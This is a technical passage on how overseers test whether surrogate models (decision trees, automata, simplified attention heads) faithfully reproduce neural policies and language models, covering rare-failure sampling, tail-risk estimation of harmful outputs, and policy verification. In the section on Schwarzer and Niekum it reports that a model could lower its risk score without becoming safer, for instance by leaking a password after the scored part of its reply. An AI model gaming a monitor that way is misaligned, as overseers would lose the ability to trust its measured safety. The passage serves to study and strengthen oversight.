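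Strata can also be defined by the network's actions. If a network brakes in one state in 1,000, a surrogate that never brakes has 99.9% fidelity. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) reports fidelity for a yes-or-no decision as two rates, one for inputs where the original model's output is yes and one for inputs where it is no. The surrogate that never brakes has 0% fidelity in states where the network brakes and 100% in states where it doesn't.

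Poyiadzi and colleagues also studied how fidelity depends on the size of the region a surrogate covers. They drew 2,000 points uniformly from a circle around a chosen input, labeled them with a neural network, and fitted a linear classifier to the labels. As they made the circle smaller, fidelity rose, and the weight on one of the two inputs changed from positive to negative. An overseer who relied on a surrogate fitted to a large circle would have been wrong about the direction of that input's effect near the chosen point.

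Uniform sampling tests rare states as often as common ones, which makes it useful off the training distribution. With many input variables, however, covering even a small region takes a great many points, and some may be states that no run can reach.

To use strata, the tester has to name the dangerous states in advance and produce enough of them. Floor B gets its own score only if the tester knows that floor type matters. Each stratum's score is also an average, so it can hide divergence in a smaller region, just as the overall score can.

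### Weighting disagreements by their consequences

Some disagreements are harmless even in a dangerous stratum, for example when two policies pass a pillar on different sides. A tester can account for this by weighting each disagreement by the harm it adds.

Let h(s) be the probability that a run ends in harm if the network acts from state s onwards. Let h(s, a) be the same probability if the first action is a and the network acts afterwards. If the run has a fixed length, both also depend on how many steps remain. For a surrogate σ and a network π,

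$$\Pr\nolimits_{\sigma}(\text{harm})-\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{harm})=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\bigl(h(s_t,\sigma(s_t))-h(s_t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the average is over the surrogate's runs. This is a version of the performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. To see why it holds, imagine that the surrogate controls the first t steps and the network controls the rest. Giving the surrogate one more step changes the probability of harm by the average value of one term in the sum. Adding up these changes takes us from a run that the network controls to one that the surrogate controls.

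If both policies are deterministic, every step on which they agree contributes zero, and every disagreement is weighted by the risk it adds. The network that stops on B and goes on A and C never crashes. A surrogate that always goes has 99% fidelity but crashes in 0.1% of episodes, while one that always stops has 1% fidelity and never crashes. Farooq and Iqbal's bound in effect gives every disagreement the maximum weight of 1, which is why it came to 4.2.

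The terms can be negative, so a surrogate that is too bold in some states and too cautious in others may have a total near zero. A tester looking for dangerous disagreements should therefore examine the terms individually or sum their absolute values. The sum also depends on how often the surrogate visits each state, so the tester has to recompute it if the mix of floors changes.

Estimating h(s, a) can take a lot of computation, because it requires many simulated runs from each disagreement. An added risk of 0.1% will probably not show up in 100 runs. The simulator also has to be accurate in rare states, where people have the least data to check it.

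### Sampling and searching for rare failures

A tester who knows roughly where the dangerous states are can use importance sampling, which samples those states more often and then corrects for the oversampling. If state x has probability P(x) in ordinary use and Q(x) in the test, the tester weights each disagreement at x by P(x)/Q(x). The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the disagreement rate in ordinary use.

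Suppose a region makes up one state in 100,000, and the tester draws half of 10,000 test states from it. Each of those 5,000 states has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If the surrogate disagrees with the network in 2,500 of them, the region contributes 2,500 × 0.00002/10,000 to the overall disagreement rate, or five disagreements per million states.

The estimate is less reliable if Q rarely samples a region where failures occur. Suppose one state in 10,000 belongs to a second region in which the surrogate is always wrong, but the test draws from it only once in a million samples. About 99% of tests with 10,000 samples will miss the region and estimate its contribution as zero. The others will usually find one example, give it a weight of 100, and estimate a contribution of 1%, which is 100 times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but almost every test gives a falsely reassuring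 result. If Q never samples the region, even the average estimate is too low.

Uesato and colleagues chose Q with the predictor they had trained on weaker versions of the agent. The predictor estimates f(x), the probability of failure from starting position x. They show that estimating the failure rate takes the fewest episodes when Q is proportional to P(x)√f(x). A start that is 100 times as likely as another to end in failure therefore gets only ten times as much sampling relative to P. Sampling the riskiest starts more heavily would leave too few episodes for the many starts that each carry a small risk.

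They tested the method in 2018 on the standing humanoid and on a simulated racing car, where a failure was any collision with a wall. In the median case, the search found a failure in 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 750 episodes for the car instead of 11,000, and 15,000 for the humanoid instead of 510,000. The gain is smaller for estimation because the tester has to sample every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

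Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, rerunning the starting positions that had caused failures during training. It found no failures in one humanoid agent because the agent had learned to handle those positions, though it still fell from others. Similarly, retesting a surrogate on the disagreements it was retrained on can miss disagreements elsewhere.

The predictor works only if weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If training removes all the early kinds of failure and introduces a new one, the tester will look in the wrong places. As partial protection, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Their predictor for the humanoid also gives higher failure probabilities to starting conditions unlike any in its data.

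An overseer could adapt this approach to look for disagreements between a surrogate and a network. Cruder surrogates, such as smaller decision trees, disagree with the network more often, so a predictor trained on their disagreements might indicate where to test the final surrogate. This assumes that the crude and final surrogates disagree with the network in related states. Checking a state requires only the two policies' actions, not a simulated run. Some methods for extracting automata already search for counterexamples.

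### Estimating rare outputs of language models

For a language model, a state is a piece of text, and there are far too many texts to test them all. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when given random text. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. Each target token had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running the model on about 4.3 billion random texts. They limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most targets even once.

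Two of the methods use importance sampling. They calculate which changes to the input would make the target more likely, sample more inputs of that kind, and reweight the results. Two others, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need an input that produces the target. The better one records the network's final internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts, one along a direction that favors the target and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, so n records give n² artificial ones, and counts how many produce the target.

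Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and recombining activations also did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. In their example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is practically impossible, but we can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. Recombining activations requires assuming that the two parts of the activations vary independently in the rare region, even when both are extreme.

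Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an overseer would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models without this adjustment. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but usually overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets.

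Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, copies the survivors, varies the copies at random, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the population survives each of nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. The method's estimates were less biased than the other method's, but their accuracy varied more from target to target. Which method scored better overall depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. The method that tended to overestimate scored better when underestimates counted much more than overestimates, so a safety auditor might reasonably prefer it.

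The new method relies on a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The method can also reach activations that no text would produce. They describe the results as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds. Both studies cover only single tokens, random text and very small models.

In ordinary use, language models also choose their words partly at random, so even a fixed question can occasionally get a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

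To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations so that it complied more often, sampled answers from the altered model, and reweighted them. The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is when harmful answers are rarest. The method also requires access to the model's weights and another model to judge which answers are harmful.

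Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when another model rephrased the request without attempting a jailbreak. A test result for one input therefore may not carry over to others with the same meaning.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, need no altered model because they sample only from the original. They use the model's internal activations to identify partly written answers that seem likely to become harmful, and repeatedly shift effort towards them. This helps only if the activations contain an early sign of harm.

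### Forecasting rare behavior from a smaller sample

The methods described so far estimate a probability by producing the rare event or something close to it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from inputs that mostly don't cause failures. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. They then forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of queries.

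The forecast relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues expect −log Q(n) to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 above 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 will exceed 10^−2 and one in 100,000 will exceed 10^−1. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to transformed values for the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation.

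They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated this risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed values.

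An overseer could try the same approach on a surrogate if the network assigns a probability to each action. Each state's score would be the probability that the network takes a different action from the surrogate. A test with no disagreements would still provide 10,000 scores, and the highest could indicate how close the two policies came to disagreeing.

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the riskiest queries in the evaluation already follow the pattern of the far tail. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine what happens when the second assumption fails. If the pattern changes farther into the tail, the forecast can be too high or too low. If deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation happens to lack, the forecast tends to be too low. On real user prompts marked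 as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested.

In one of their experiments, which resembles the example of the robot's floors, an agent crosses grid worlds, about 0.15% of which contain many traps. A sample of 96 grids usually includes none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 includes about three. A line fitted to the highest scores from a trap-free sample describes only how the agent fails without traps. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecast based only on common inputs can succeed if scores on those inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

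Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the agent so that its worst scores lie closer to the forecast line. In the grid world, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as training directly for higher reward. In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, it reduced the error by a factor of about 60, while training directly against leaks reduced it by a factor of less than 6. They warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, after the part that is scored. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model and found 388 leaks before training and none afterwards. The training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of trap that nobody has thought to include.

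## What do decision trees and automata extracted from a policy preserve?

Most methods for extracting decision trees and automata from a policy fit a surrogate, search for states where it disagrees with the network, and use those states to refit it. The behavior the final surrogate preserves depends on where the method searches for errors and which errors it counts as serious.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

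The best-known method for trees is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced in 2018. It builds on Ross and colleagues' idea of running the imitator and asking the expert what it would have done. VIPER needs a simulator, the network, and the network's own estimates of V and Q. It works in rounds:

1. Run the network in the simulator and record each state with the network's action.
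2. Draw a training set from all the records so far, favoring states with a high weight, and fit a decision tree to it.
3. Run the new tree, ask the network for its action in every state the tree visits, and add these pairs to the records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and keep the best tree.

The weight of a state is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

the most that a single wrong action could cost there, according to the network. If every action is worth about the same, the weight is close to zero and the tree can ignore the state.

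The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, a tree with 769 nodes matched the original network's perfect score of 21. Without the weights, the same procedure needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues also prove that a weighted loss gives a better bound on lost reward, but the proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have. The bound doesn't cover VIPER's trees.

In one of their examples, the original policy walks left along a corridor and makes one different move at the end, which earns T. A surrogate that always goes left matches it on all but about one step and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees on a large share of steps but earns almost T at the other end. The weighted loss is lower for the second surrogate. That suits someone who wants to deploy the surrogate, but not an overseer who wants to predict the original policy, because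 the second surrogate gets the first move wrong.

### Which policy each proof concerns

Bastani and colleagues verified four properties. Each proof concerns a tree, and one of those trees does not even come from a neural network.

| Property | Policy the proof covers | Model of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The paddle never misses the ball in a simplified Pong | a 31-node tree after a repair, or the unrepaired tree with a longer paddle | exact and frictionless, with the ball starting in the upper half |
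| The pole stays up for the first 10 steps in cart-pole | a 3-node tree | linear approximation, with starts close to upright |
| The pole settles at upright in cart-pole | another 3-node tree, fitted to a classical controller | polynomial approximation, with starts within 0.03 of upright |
| Small input changes don't alter the action in five chosen states | the 769-node tree for Atari Pong | none needed |

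The simplified Pong tree played perfectly in simulation but still needed a repair. A solver found a starting position for the ball, near the side of the screen, from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, so the extraction had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues removed it by adding a node to the tree, and found that making the paddle one unit longer also worked. They note that the network could have other faults.

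In cart-pole, by contrast, the network kept the pole from falling but did not bring it to rest, and neither did the tree fitted to the network. Bastani and colleagues therefore fitted a new tree to a controller from classical control theory that has stability guarantees. Because this tree was not fitted to the network, the resulting proof contains no information about the network.

Even the comparison of verification times uses a separate network, trained on the same seven features as the Atari tree, because the network the tree was extracted from reads images. Checking the tree took under three seconds per state. Checking the separate network with a neural network verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and timed out after an hour on the other.

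### What the weighting protects

VIPER's weights protect an overseer only if the network's value estimates reflect the harm. Suppose the robot's reward includes a penalty for crashing. On floor B, going is then worth 0.9 minus a tenth of the penalty, and stopping is worth 0. The weights on floors A and C are 1 and 0.9.

| Crash penalty | Value of going on B | Weight of B | Share of B in the tree's training set |
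|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | −9.1 | 9.1 | 8.4% |

B floors make up 1% of the robot's floors. With a penalty of 100, VIPER increases their share of the training set eightfold, as an overseer would want. With a penalty of 10, the network still stops on B floors, but its values for stopping and going are nearly equal, so VIPER cuts their share to a tenth of what plain sampling would give. With a penalty of 9, the training set contains no B floors. A small tree could then go on every floor and crash on one B floor in ten, with almost no increase in weighted loss.

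No penalty size makes the weighting protect against harms that the designer left out of the reward. If a robot can pass a shelf on either side and the reward ignores scratches, both sides have the same value. The network may always choose the side that avoids scratches, but the weight is zero, so training does not push the tree to copy that choice.

When a training method produces action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability instead, as Bastani and colleagues did for simplified Pong and cart-pole. A state where the network brakes with probability 0.99 and goes with probability 0.01 then gets a weight of about 4.6, whether going would cause a scratch or a fatal crash. The weight measures the network's confidence, which reflects how bad a mistake would be only if training made it do so.

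Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) also argue, in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, that VIPER's weights separate right actions from wrong ones but don't rank the wrong ones. If braking is worth 1, coasting 0.9 and accelerating −10, the state has a weight of 11, and the tree receives the same penalty for coasting as for accelerating. Their method instead penalizes the tree for the value it loses by the action it picks. They can add a fixed penalty for any disagreement, which keeps the tree closer to the original policy.

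The other objection is that VIPER runs the tree and adds the states it visits to the training data, though the network might never reach some of them. These states influence where the tree splits, which can make the tree less consistent with the network in the states the network does reach. Training on them helps a deployed tree recover from its own mistakes, but an overseer who only wants to predict the network gains little from accuracy in states that only the tree visits.

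### Counting steps until the two policies part

Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues, in *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, propose a measure designed for transferring proofs. The non-divergent path length is the number of steps at the start of a run for which the surrogate σ chooses the same actions as the original:

$$L=\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\sigma(s_1)=a_1,\ \ldots,\ \sigma(s_t)=a_t\bigr].$$

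Matches after the first disagreement don't count, because the surrogate would then be in a different state. If a run has 100 steps and the policies differ only on the third, fidelity is 99% but L is 2.

Since the two policies produce the same run until they part, the original can fail within k steps only if the surrogate also fails in that time or they part first:

$$\Pr(\text{original fails within }k)\le\Pr(\text{surrogate fails within }k)+\Pr(L<k).$$

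Suppose a verifier proves that a tree is safe for 10 steps, and the tree matches the network for the first 10 steps of 3,000 independent runs. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that the network fails within 10 steps in at most 0.1% of runs. Farooq and Iqbal's bound has the same structure, but its last term is H·ε, which counts every disagreement in a run instead of only the first.

Abdelzad and colleagues prove that the average of L is the same whether the original or the surrogate generates the runs. A tester therefore doesn't have to decide whose visitation distribution to use, as they would when measuring fidelity.

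They then tested existing methods by this standard. On CartPole, with equal amounts of training data, trees from VIPER and from Ross and colleagues' method had much higher error rates than trees fitted by plain imitation of the network's runs. The errors peaked within the first 20 steps, and Bastani and colleagues' safety proof for cart-pole covers the first 10. Both methods inherit accuracy bounds, but Abdelzad and colleagues point out that these hold only asymptotically in run length. Fitting a tree to only the first 40 steps of each run worked even better than plain imitation of whole runs.

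Their own algorithm records each of the network's runs only up to one step past the point where the previous tree diverged, fits a new tree to these records, and repeats. They ran 50 experiments of 40 rounds on each of three tasks, and the algorithm achieved longer matching paths than plain imitation on all three. On MountainCar, plain imitation got steadily worse with more data, probably because a tree of limited depth used its splits on later parts of the run. On Pong, where a full run lasts about 1,600 steps, the matching path under plain imitation shrank to nearly zero, while the new algorithm's was still growing after 40 rounds.

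Pong also shows a limit that no training method can overcome. The network takes four image frames as input, while the tree takes seven numbers computed from them. The network acts differently in some game states that have the same seven numbers, so any tree must fail to match the network's action in at least one of them. In the terms of the hierarchy, the map from images to numbers isn't π-irrelevant for this network.

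Judging surrogates by reward reverses the ranking of methods. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 small policies by imitation and compared their rewards. Ross and colleagues' method clearly beat plain imitation on classic control tasks and simulated robots. The two results are compatible because training on the surrogate's own runs teaches it to recover after it has left the original's path, which improves its reward but doesn't delay the first departure.

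The path length does not measure how serious a disagreement is, so a harmless one at the second step counts as worse than a fatal one at the fiftieth. Like fidelity, it depends on the starting states, so a tester has to measure it again if those states change.

### Automata and the network's memory

A decision tree reads only the current state, so it can't represent a network whose output also depends on earlier inputs. Recurrent networks carry information about those inputs in an internal state, a list of numbers passed from one step to the next. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extract finite automata from recurrent networks that accept or reject sequences of symbols (*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*).

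L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton by sending two kinds of query to a teacher, here a neural network. A membership query checks whether the teacher accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and requests a counterexample if it isn't. Running the network on the sequence answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are probably intractable, because there are infinitely many sequences to compare.

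Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second model. They divide the network's internal states into groups, starting with a single group, and explore this grouped model and the proposed automaton in parallel. When the two conflict, they run the network on the sequences involved. If the automaton is wrong about one of them, they give that sequence to L* as a counterexample, and L* produces a larger automaton. If the grouped model is wrong, they split one of its groups in two. Every counterexample is therefore a sequence on which the automaton and the network differ, and concrete inputs justify every state in the final automaton.

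Extraction can end with an automaton that differs from the network. Suppose a network reads a robot's event log and should reject any log in which the robot moves while a door is open. In training, no door stays open for more than ten events, and the network has learned to forget an open door after twelve. L* proposes an automaton with three states: door closed, door open, and rule broken. The search groups the network's internal states, and if one uneventful step with the door open leaves the network in the same group as before, the search stops extending that sequence. It therefore never tests a log with twelve uneventful steps, and the automaton agrees with the model built from the groups. Weiss and colleagues state that this agreement doesn't guarantee equivalence with the network.

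Still, the search can find errors that a test set misses. Weiss and colleagues applied it to networks with 100% accuracy on training and test data for simple languages. Some had not learned the intended rule, and the method readily produced sequences they misclassified. These sequences may be more useful to an overseer than the automaton, because anyone can confirm them by running the network. For some networks the exchange runs for a long time and yields automata with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues set time or size limits and keep the last automaton proposed.

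An automaton that matched the network on every sequence would preserve a great deal, because L* proposes the smallest automaton consistent with what it has learned, and the smallest automaton for a deterministic machine merges two states exactly when they are bisimilar. But the automaton models only the network. It contains no transition probabilities for floors or doors, so an overseer who wants a crash probability has to combine it with a model of the environment. It also covers only the symbols in its alphabet.

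Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract a similar machine from recurrent policies. They insert bottlenecks that restrict the network's memory and observations to a limited number of discrete values, then build the machine from recorded runs. Three memory states and ten observations were enough for a perfect Pong policy. Merging memory states that choose the same action and respond alike to every observation gives a bisimulation of the controller, but only for combinations of memory and observation that appear in the runs, because the machine has no recorded transitions for the others. The machine also describes the network with the bottlenecks inserted, which may act differently from the original.

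The abstract policy graphs in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) group the environment's states instead. Each graph is a Markov chain over these groups, built from the policy's value function and a set of observed transitions. It can be used to answer questions about the future that a tree alone can't. The graph is an on-policy bisimulation only if all the states in each node have the same probabilities of moving to every other node. If a node contains states that merely share an action, the graph is closer to π-irrelevance with averaged transitions. For the always-going robot, it would then give a crash probability of 0.001, which is wrong in a building full of B floors.

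### Refinement until a proof or a real failure

Weiss and colleagues' procedure is an instance of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A verifier builds a coarse model of the original system and checks whether the model satisfies a property. If it does, and the model permits everything the original can do, then the original satisfies the property too. If the model violates the property, the verifier checks whether the same violation occurs in the original. If it does, the failure is real. If not, the model was too coarse, and the verifier refines it just enough to exclude the false alarm and checks again.

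The more thorough the search for counterexamples, the more the final result guarantees. VIPER checks only the states that its trees visit, and automaton extraction explores a model that groups states together and may be wrong. If a solver considers every possible state, ending the loop because no counterexamples remain can count as a proof.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues use such a solver in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Their method, policy predicate abstraction, groups states that satisfy the same conditions from a list. It connects the groups as in one-way simulation, but only by moves that the policy's chosen actions can cause. If no path leads from the allowed starting states to an unsafe group, the policy is safe.

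For example, a robot starts several meters from a wall, carries no load, and never picks one up. Its network turns it away one meter before the wall unless it is carrying a load. If the only condition is "touching the wall", the solver finds a state, one meter away with a load, from which the network drives the robot into the wall. The model therefore contains a path to a collision that the robot can't follow. Adding the condition "carrying a load" separates the states and removes every path to a collision. The proof works for any starting distance because it rests on what the network does one meter from the wall. It doesn't cover robots that start with a load, but this exclusion is explicit, unlike in a sample of runs.

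This method's conclusions apply to the original policy because it simplifies the states and leaves the policy intact. Earlier researchers developed it for neural networks, but solver queries about networks are slow. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted ensembles of up to 30 decision trees to the networks. In their discrete planning tasks, the ensembles' fidelity was close to 100% in almost all cases. The solver verified some ensembles within seconds, while checks of the corresponding networks had not finished after 12 hours.

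The result for the Turtlebot 3 robot shows why the faster proof about the ensembles can't replace the slower one about the network. One of the neural policies was unsafe because it could drive into a wall. Jain and colleagues trained ensembles on a million sampled states labeled by this policy and kept those with the highest fidelity on 10,000 others. These ensembles were safe because they rotated in the last step before the wall, where the network drove on. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged the difference. Verifying only the ensembles would have correctly proved them safe but missed that the network was unsafe.

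In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues use counterexamples to change the policy. They search for unsafe runs and find the decision in each run after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. They then change the ensemble's leaf values as little as possible so that it decides differently in those states, and repeat the process. Once the search finds no new faults, they check the resulting policy with a verifier.

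In one benchmark, a truck delivers packages along an icy road, and the initial policy could fail from 99.6% of the starting states tested. Correcting 27 decisions reduced this to zero, and the verifier proved the repaired policy safe. Cascioli and colleagues report such a proof for six of the benchmarks they list. In most of the others, the policy became safer, but the verifier ran out of time or memory. Repairs can also make a policy reach its goal less often. In one block-stacking task, the success rate fell from 92% to 37% because the repaired policy sometimes went in circles.

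The repairs work because adjusting a leaf changes the decision in many similar states at once. When Cascioli and colleagues instead blocked the same 27 decisions one state at a time, without changing any others, the truck's policy could still fail from 28.7% of the starting states. Changing many states at once is useful in a policy that someone will deploy, but each repair also takes the ensemble further from the neural network it originally imitated, making the ensemble weaker evidence about that network.

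### Searching all small trees

If the tree itself will be deployed, there may be no need for an original policy. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents a method that searches all decision trees up to a chosen size for the one that reaches a goal fastest. The method needs only a deterministic simulator, a list of starting states, and a list of thresholds at which the tree may split.

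The number of possible trees grows exponentially with the number of splits. With 80 possible splits and two actions, there are about 8 million trees with three splits of a given shape, and about 5 quadrillion with seven. Demirović and colleagues avoid running most of them by detecting when two trees must produce the same run. If a variable never takes a value between 1 and 2.3 during a run, splitting at 2 instead of 1 changes nothing, so the search skips the tree that splits at 2. For trees of depth two on CartPole, this reduced the number of simulated trees from 2.2 million to 49,000. Raising the limit from three splits to six still increased the running time from 0.1 to 40 seconds, and VIPER's tree for Atari Pong has hundreds of splits.

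The two trees choose the same actions on the recorded run but different actions when the variable is 1.5. Because of the shortcut, the search keeps one tree without comparing what they do at that value. Its guarantee of optimality covers only the listed starting states, and a new starting state could lead directly to a state where the two trees differ.

A policy's size also limits what it can learn by imitation. In Kohler and colleagues' experiments, small policies could solve Pong, which has 20 state variables, and a simulated robot-running task, which has 17, but none solved the game Seaquest, which has 180.

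### Equality on every input

The strongest requirement is that the surrogate give the same output as the original on every possible input. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a method by Emine and colleagues that achieves this for ensembles of decision trees. It gives each tree j in the ensemble a new weight w_j, drops the trees whose weight is zero, and requires

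$$\sum_j w_j\bigl(h_j^{H(x)}(x)-h_j^{y}(x)\bigr)\ge 1\qquad\text{for every input }x\text{ and every class }y\ne H(x),$$

where H(x) is the original ensemble's answer and h_j^y(x) is tree j's score for class y. The condition says that the original's answer must still win by a clear margin everywhere.

There are too many inputs to write out the condition for each, so the method starts with the conditions for a few. It finds the smallest weights that satisfy them, then uses a solver to search for an input on which the reduced and original ensembles disagree. If the solver finds one, the method adds that input's condition and computes new weights. Once the solver proves that no such input exists, fidelity is 100% over the whole input space, including inputs absent from the data.

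If the ensemble were a policy, this equality would still hold under new starting states, new dynamics and human overrides, and a safety proof for the reduced ensemble would also apply to the original.

The method is practical because a tree ensemble divides its inputs into finitely many boxes and gives one answer in each. For neural networks, Vidal and Ferry report a narrower kind of exact simplification, in which a solver finds neurons that behave in a fixed way on all inputs, so they can be removed without changing any output. They add that the size of modern networks limits the direct use of such solvers. Exact equality also limits how much simpler a surrogate can be, because the surrogate must reproduce every quirk of the original.

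Two extensions from 2026 weaken this guarantee to get smaller ensembles. Yajima and Matsui require equality only in a region that resembles the training data, calibrated to contain a chosen share of that data. Akkerman and colleagues further limit the requirement to inputs in that region on which the original is confident. Both allow any disagreement outside the region, so an overseer who needs to know what the original does in unfamiliar states would have to use the version without these restrictions.

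## Do simplified versions of language models stay faithful on new inputs?

Because a decision tree small enough to read can't stand in for a modern language model, researchers usually simplify one part of the model, for example by reducing its internal activations to a few dimensions. They then work out the model's algorithm from the simplified version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these simplified models still match the originals on new kinds of input.

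### Brackets and code

Friedman and colleagues first trained small transformers to close nested brackets. After `( [ { } ]`, for example, the next closing bracket has to be round, because only the round bracket is still open. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and the training data was 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models were perfect on strings that repeated a pattern of opening and closing seen in training but used different bracket types. They were nearly perfect on new patterns and right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

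An attention head gives most weight to the earlier positions whose keys best match the current position's query. Each position has its own query and key, which are lists of numbers. In these models, the first layer computes the nesting depth, and the second uses it to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways and left the rest of the model unchanged.

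| Simplification | Familiar patterns | New patterns | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep only the few directions in which queries and keys vary most | nearly 100% agreement with four dimensions | clearly lower agreement | clearly lower agreement |
| replace each query and key with the center of its cluster | close to the original | lower agreement | lower agreement |
| one-hot attention: give all the weight to the best match | close to the original | close to the original | slightly more accurate than the original |

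The first two simplifications were fitted to 1,000 training strings, and they seem to keep coarse features and lose fine ones. One component of the queries and keys separates odd depths from even ones. A surrogate that kept only this component and looked for the most recent opening bracket of the right parity would correctly choose the round bracket, at depth 1, after `( [ ]`. After `( [ { } ]`, it would wrongly choose the curly bracket, at depth 3. Friedman and colleagues found errors like this, two levels too high or too low, in both the original model and an eight-dimensional version. But the eight-dimensional version also did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

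Dimension reduction keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that matter most for the task. If parity shifts an activation by 10 in either direction and a finer signal shifts it by 1, a one-dimensional summary keeps parity, which accounts for about 99% of the variance, and loses the finer signal. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data could help in some cases, but a feature can account for little of the variance even when the data include it.

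One-hot attention erred in the other direction. On deeper strings, the original model sometimes gives the most weight to the right bracket but also some to others, which can lead to a wrong answer. One-hot attention removes this extra weight, so an overseer who relied on it would overestimate how well the original handles deeper strings. The overseer would not have caught this with the test on new patterns, because one-hot attention passed it.

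Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. When they simplified one head at a time, agreement with the original model was consistently higher in Java than in the other languages. They measured agreement only where the original was right, so the results don't show whether the simplified models reproduce its mistakes.

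The largest gap was for words that had already appeared in the same function. Reducing a single head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unseen languages. The head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. The gap was smaller for white space and keywords, which depend more on nearby characters. More deeply nested Java showed no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

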